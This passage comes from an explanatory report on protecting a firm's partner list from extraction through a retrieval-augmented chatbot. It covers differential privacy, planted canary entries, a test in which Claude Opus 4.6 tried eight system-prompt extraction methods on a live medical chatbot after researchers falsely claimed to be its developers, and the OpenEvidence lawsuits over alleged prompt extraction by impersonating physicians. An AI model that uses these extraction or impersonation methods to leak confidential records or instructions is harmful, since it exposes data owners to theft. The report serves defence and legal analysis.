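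The remedy is for the program to decide whether to answer based only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the new answer. The user could then predict every refusal, so she learns nothing from a refusal. But the program also has to refuse the second question when the answer would have been harmless.

The disclosure budget described above can still leak information after a customer has used it up. Suppose a customer has used a budget of two on Ravensgill and Otterburn, and now asks about York. If the chatbot answers when Ravensgill is the best match but refuses when the best match is a new partner, a refusal reveals that the firm has another partner near York. To prevent this, the chatbot should stop searching the partner records once the budget is used up. It can then repeat the two names and the sales team's number, whichever town the customer mentions.

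Another possible defence is to give approximate answers. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out the limits of this defence in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their model, each entry in a database has one secret yes-or-no value, such as whether a partner's contract ends this year. A user can choose any group of entries and ask how many of them have the value yes, and the system gives a slightly wrong number.

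If a rival had an answer for every possible group of partners, each within five of the true count, and wrote down a list of 400 yes-or-no values that fitted every answer to within five, at least 380 of those values would be correct. The partners that the list wrongly marks as yes form a group whose true count is zero, while the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within five of the system's answer, so the group has at most ten members. The same argument limits the wrong noes to ten.

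Nobody could ask about all 2<sup>400</sup> groups. Dinur and Nissim proved that asking about a manageable number of random groups is enough to recover nearly all the values if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. For 400 partners the square root is 20, although the theorem describes large databases and doesn't give an exact threshold for a small one. A system that answers many questions about its records therefore has to make large errors or eventually stop answering.

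### Noise and the privacy budget

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the answers, grew out of this work. A number called ε sets the limit for each answer, and the privacy budget is the total ε that the system may use across all answers. Two answers with an ε of 0.5 each use at most 1 of that budget. A smaller budget requires more random error, or noise, in the answers.

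The method works well for totals. Suppose someone asks how many partners the example firm has in the north-west, where the true number is 60. With the usual kind of noise and ε at 0.5, the reply is off by two on average, so it might be 58 or 63, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A user could average the noise away by asking 100 times and getting fresh noise each time, but that would use a total ε of 50, and a budget of 10 allows only 20 such answers.

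"Which partner serves Leeds?" has no approximate answer, because a slightly wrong name belongs to a different company or to none. In *RAG with Differential Privacy*, Grislain (2024) applies differential privacy to written answers. His system gives the language model one retrieved document at a time, collects its predictions for the next word, and combines them with some randomness, so that no single document has much influence. He tested it on about 5,000 invented medical records containing made-up diseases, with ε at about 5. The answers were reasonably accurate only when at least 100 documents contained similar information. The system is designed to suppress facts specific to one individual, so it would tend to suppress Ravensgill's name, which appears in only one partner record.

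Answering many questions makes it harder to stay within the privacy budget. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) conserves the budget by using it only for words that require the private documents. With ε at about 10, its system answered single questions better than a model without retrieval did. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating such a single-question method might require an ε as high as 1,000 to stay useful, which gives almost no protection.

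Private-RAG avoids this by giving each document a separate budget and drawing on that budget only when the document passes a relevance threshold. This works best when different questions need different documents. In two of the test sets that Wu and colleagues used, each with 100 questions, most documents came up for only one or two. The example firm's customers are less evenly spread, so a popular partner in Leeds would drop out of the search long before one in rural Wales.

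Wang and colleagues tested IKEA against a search based on Grislain's method. The search used a random similarity cut-off, with ε at 0.5, instead of always returning the k best matches. They calculated the efficiency scores by dividing by k times the number of questions, even when the search returned fewer documents.

| Collection | IKEA's efficiency, ordinary search | IKEA's efficiency, private search | Fall in documents returned per question |
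|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 93% | 55% | 21% |
| Harry Potter | 85% | 75% | 19% |
| Pokémon | 75% | 55% | 10% |

The private search slowed extraction but did not stop it. On the Harry Potter collection, IKEA's efficiency fell by a smaller proportion than the number of documents returned, so returning fewer documents may explain the whole drop. On the other two collections, the randomness evidently disrupted IKEA's planning as well. Wang and colleagues warn that returning fewer documents may also make answers worse for honest users, but they did not measure this. Only the search was private in this test, so the generator still read real documents and could have named any partner it found in them.

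Even a perfect version of differential privacy would not hide the regions where the firm has few partners. The method hides whether any particular company is on the list, but it allows accurate totals. If the chatbot reported about 60 partners in the north-west and about two in Scotland, a rival could tell that the firm was weak in Scotland even if either number were off by two.

### Planted entries

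A firm that can't prevent extraction may still be able to detect it with planted text. The system in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds meaningless marker strings to the retrieved records before the model reads them. The markers have no use in a normal answer, so if one appears in the output, the model is probably copying its records, and the system cuts the answer off. Because a user might tell the model to leave the markers out, the system also runs a second copy of the request with an instruction to print the marker, and treats a missing marker as a sign of tampering.

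This defence is meant to counter copying. Xie and colleagues treat leaks through ordinary questions as a different problem and point out that legitimate answers draw on the same records as leaks. A referral to Ravensgill would contain no marker, whether a customer or a rival asked for it.

The planted text has to look like a partner to catch a rival who asks ordinary questions. Owners of mailing lists have long used this method, adding a few false names with addresses they control. If a letter arrives at one of those addresses from a company that never paid for the list, they know someone has misused it. The example firm could invent a partner called Calder Tills, with a telephone number that rings in the firm's own office. A competitor who calls to recruit Calder Tills must have got the name from the firm's records, directly or through someone else.

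A few planted entries are enough. If a rival collects a random share s of the list, and the firm has planted d false partners, the chance that the rival picks up at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^d$$

If a firm adds five false partners to its list, a rival that collects half the list has a 97% chance of getting at least one. Asking again in a new chat won't expose a false partner, because its name recurs like a real one. Checking the company register or searching for the partner's website might, unless the firm has registered a company under that name and built it a website.

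A planted entry can also help show who took the list. The firm could give each licensed customer a different phone number for the same real partner, with every number forwarding to that partner. If a competitor's recruiter calls the number that the chatbot gave to one account, the firm knows which account to investigate. The recruiter can avoid this by looking up the partner's public number. Even a call to the special number proves only which account the information came from, since the owner may have passed it on or lost control of the account.

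None of this stops a rival from collecting or using the real names, and the firm learns about the extraction only when somebody contacts a false partner. Customers may get the false names too. If each answer named five partners at random from 400 real and five false ones, about 6% of answers would include a false one. The firm can reduce this by placing false partners in areas where customers rarely ask for help. A shop owner whose tills have failed may still call a false partner such as Calder Tills, so someone at the firm has to answer that number and find her a real installer.

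## Documented cases and trade-secret law

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a rival taking a partner list by asking a company chatbot ordinary questions. The closest confirmed case is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which US courts found competitors liable for copying a database of life-insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look them up one at a time. For chatbots, the public record consists of researchers' tests, accusations in lawsuits that ended without a verdict, and viral posts.

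The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no such loss has happened. If a rival collected the example firm's list, nothing would be missing, and the logs would show people asking for installers and getting correct answers. Partners might mention calls from a competitor's recruiter, but recruiters call resellers anyway. A firm that did find out might keep quiet to avoid alarming its partners. But rivals may rarely bother, because in many trades they can find most partners in directories or at trade fairs.

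### A test of a live medical chatbot

Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, tested an unnamed public chatbot that answers patients' questions about a disease. First they had Claude Opus 4.6 operate the chatbot through a browser and try eight ways to get its system prompt, including a direct question and a request for a poem about its purpose. The chatbot deflected most of these attempts.

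The researchers then used Chrome's built-in developer tools to inspect the data passing between the web page and the server. Each time a visitor asked a question, the system prompt and search settings passed through the visitor's browser. The server also returned data to anyone who requested it, without a login, so the researchers could get the full text of all eight documents in the knowledge base. They could also get the 1,000 most recent conversations with patients, although the chatbot's published description said it did not store chat histories.

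Nearly all of the exposure therefore came from ordinary web flaws rather than conversation. The test doesn't show that the chatbot would have resisted implicit extraction, because the testers mainly asked it for its instructions rather than for facts from its documents. The test also covers only one system. After Madrid-García and Rujas reported the flaws in April 2026, the developers took the chatbot offline.

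If the example firm had similar flaws, a rival could skip most of the questions. If the server sent the retrieved records to the browser with each answer, the shop owner in Leeds would see two names on her screen, but her browser would receive five complete records, including discounts and renewal dates. Stored conversations could reveal nearly as much. If 200 of 1,000 saved chats each named two partners at random, together they would contain about 253 of the 400 names. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend sending the browser only the answer and safe citations, and requiring a login for every interface that returns data.

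Claude never refused to help with the test. The researchers had falsely told it that they were the chatbot's developers, and a competitor could do the same.

Tests on customer databases have mostly used simulated companies. In the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, most of the models revealed a confidential score when asked directly. Experiments with planted instructions are less relevant to the partner list, because a rival can ask for an installer in York without planting any instructions.

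### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, a US company, runs an assistant that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. In 2025 the company sued three competitors over how they had questioned the assistant.

The first was Pathway Medical, a Canadian company. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in Massachusetts federal court in February, alleges that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida, then made dozens of attempts to get the assistant's system prompt, some attached to ordinary medical questions. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that she had been expecting a case of this kind.

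Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) disputes most of this. According to Pathway, the accusation is based on a single 15-minute chat in which Mullie obtained nothing confidential, because the assistant kept replying that his questions were outside its scope. Mullie, a doctor in Canada with no US identification number, gave his real name and email address. Pathway also accused an OpenEvidence engineer of posing as a doctor on Pathway's service.

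OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway, so no court decided who was right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing lawsuit against Doximity.

OpenEvidence filed that lawsuit in Massachusetts in June 2025, alleging that Doximity executives had impersonated physicians for months to extract code and expose the assistant's knowledge base, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets*. Doximity replied that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

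According to the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the defendants later admitted that they had caused someone to submit queries about a system prompt. But they had argued that the prompt could not be secret if anyone could ask the assistant for it. OpenEvidence then withdrew its trade-secret claims, so the court never ruled on that argument.

In early 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that he also allowed Doximity's counterclaims, including defamation and false advertising. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported on 15 October that the companies had agreed in principle to settle. Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI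 legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) confirmed that they were ending the dispute.

The third case is the closest in method to extracting a partner list. OpenEvidence alleged in a federal court in California that Veracity-Health had asked OpenEvidence's assistant more than 600 carefully chosen questions and used the answers to build an imitation. A similar number of questions might retrieve most of the example firm's list. OpenEvidence made no trade-secret claim, perhaps because anyone who uses the assistant can observe its answers, as Steptoe suggests. The two companies settled in autumn 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

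Many of the requests in the Pathway complaint mentioned the prompt or the assistant's instructions, so OpenEvidence could have found them by searching its logs for a few words. A search like that would not find attempts to extract a partner list through questions such as who installs tills in York.

### Viral stories about chatbots

In spring 2026, posts on social media claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug computer code for free. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots and videos were probably fake. A nearly identical story had circulated about Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, in March. Chipotle's spokesperson Sally Evans said that someone had Photoshopped the viral post and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI.

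Both companies have an interest in denying such stories. Chipotle's denial carries more weight because a named official made it and gave a specific reason the story could not be true. The behaviour is possible, and Fast Company reports that users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. Even if the McDonald's and Chipotle stories were true, they would show people using a company's language model for free, not extracting the company's records.

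### When a partner list is a trade secret

Pathway explains in its brief that the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

If a partner advertises the example firm's software, its name alone is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret under this test, because it is easy to find. The full list is more likely to qualify if no directory contains it and a competitor would need months to assemble it. Discounts and renewal dates are the most likely to qualify, because the firm's contracts require both sides to keep them secret and no one advertises them.

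Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. Steptoe recommends filters, limits on repeated queries, and giving the model only the information it needs for each question. These controls can help show that the owner meant to keep the information secret, even if someone gets past them. Restricting retrieval could reduce leaks and help the firm in court. A firm that gave its chatbot 400 complete records and relied on an instruction not to reveal them would have a weaker case.

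The owner also has to say exactly what the secret is. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not done so, because OpenEvidence compared its system prompt to a "blueprint" and a "brain" but never showed the prompt to the court, even confidentially. The example firm could easily meet this requirement by giving the judge a table of 400 partners.

Proving the loss would be harder. Pathway argued that the Act covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, but not trying to get one. If a court agreed, the firm would have to show which names the rival received, so it would need records of both the questions and the chatbot's answers. A recruiter's call to a fake partner planted in the list, such as Calder Tills, would also help show that the rival had received names from it.

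### Taking a public database one entry at a time

Compulife Software sold life-insurance quotes generated from its own database of rates. Anyone could get individual quotes from its website. It sued a group of competitors, alleging among other things that they had posed as licensed users (Greene and Grimes, 2020, *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret*). The competitors had also used an automated program to copy quotes from the website in bulk.

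The trial court accepted that the database was a trade secret but rejected the claim over the copied quotes because they were open to the public. In May 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, disagreed with that rejection. Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) reports that the court, applying Florida's trade-secret law, held that automatically copying a large part of the database could be "improper means" even if looking up quotes by hand was not. Mondaq's *Webscraping a Publicly Available Database May Constitute Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) concludes that, on this reasoning, it is no defence to have taken a protected database bit by bit through public access.

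The case returned to the lower court, which ruled for Compulife on trade secrets and against it on copyright (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*). In August 2024 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trade-secret ruling against the competitors, who had collected millions of quotes and used them to set up a rival service. According to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret*, the amount mattered because they had taken enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business.

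This reasoning supports the view that 400 harmless referrals can add up to a protected list. It also answers part of the defendants' argument in the Doximity case, since the public could ask Compulife's website for any quote too. But the small size of the partner list could weaken the example firm's claim. The Eleventh Circuit was concerned about a program that collects "an otherwise infeasible amount of data", and nobody could copy millions of quotes by hand. A person who spent three minutes on each question could ask 239 questions in about 12 hours. Even 3,200 questions, the experiments' highest estimate for retrieving 70% of the list, would take 160 hours, or four working weeks. A rival who typed every question could therefore argue that it had done nothing a customer couldn't do.

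The rival could also compare its questions to reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* notes that US law treats reverse engineering of a publicly available product as a proper way to learn a secret. The comparison is weaker for a partner list than for a model's abilities, because the list isn't part of how the chatbot works.

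Lying would make the rival's position worse, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means. The man who invented two clothes shops told several lies to get his four names. But a rival who asks which company installs the software in York makes no claim about who they are, and the chatbot will probably still answer.

### Whether a public chatbot gives the secret away

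In an article on the Doximity case, the US law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details can still be a trade secret if a language model provides them freely. The OpenEvidence cases ended without an answer. *Compulife* suggests that the answer depends on what the chatbot gives out and how much of it one person can collect. The table applies the US test to the example firm, and a court could disagree with any row.

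| Information | What the public chatbot does with it | Likely strength of a trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the 150 partners that agreed to public referrals | Gives them to anyone | Weak |
| Full list of 400, with no limit on referrals | Gives it out a few names at a time | Uncertain, and weaker if a person could collect it by hand |
| Full list of 400, with limits for each customer | Gives each customer one or two names | Stronger, because the limits show that the firm protects the whole list |
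| Discounts and renewal dates, which the chatbot reveals by mistake | Reveals some of them despite its instructions | Depends on what else the firm did to protect them |

A firm probably couldn't avoid responsibility for a disclosure by blaming its chatbot. Air Canada tried a similar argument after its chatbot invented a discount policy and a customer relied on it. According to Fast Company, the airline said the bot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the company responsible for what its website told customers. Although that case concerned a promise rather than a secret, it suggests that a court may treat a chatbot's referral as the firm's own disclosure.

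### Contracts and computer-misuse claims

A firm can also sue for breach of contract over how somebody used its chatbot, without proving that the list is a trade secret. OpenEvidence kept its contract claim against Doximity after withdrawing its trade-secret claims. Steptoe advises developers to forbid automated collection and high-volume harvesting of answers in their terms of use.

The terms may not bind a visitor who never agreed to them. Pathway argued that a website's terms are unenforceable in Massachusetts unless users have to accept them. The example firm could make visitors click to accept its terms before they use the chatbot, which would take a shop owner a second or two. The firm would then have to show that a particular rival had clicked and that the rival's questions had broken the terms. A rule against "collecting partner data" would be easier to apply to a rival's 200 questions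 than to a customer's three.

Computer-misuse law fits an open chatbot less well. Pathway argued that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not apply to public websites, citing a 2022 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Judge Stearns let the computer-fraud claim against Doximity proceed, but a US judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. OpenEvidence also reserved full access for medical professionals, whereas the example firm's public chatbot has no such barrier for a rival to get around.

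US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. According to Pathway, a 2024 US Copyright Office report concluded that hostile prompts don't count as bypassing a lock because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

All of these rulings and arguments except the Air Canada decision come from the United States. The example firm's partners and customers are in Britain, where courts don't have to follow US decisions. The EU rules that Steptoe discusses mainly require more openness. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the models' training and testing. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people can obtain meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them, even when a company claims trade secrecy. Neither rule would require a firm to publish a list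 of its resale partners.
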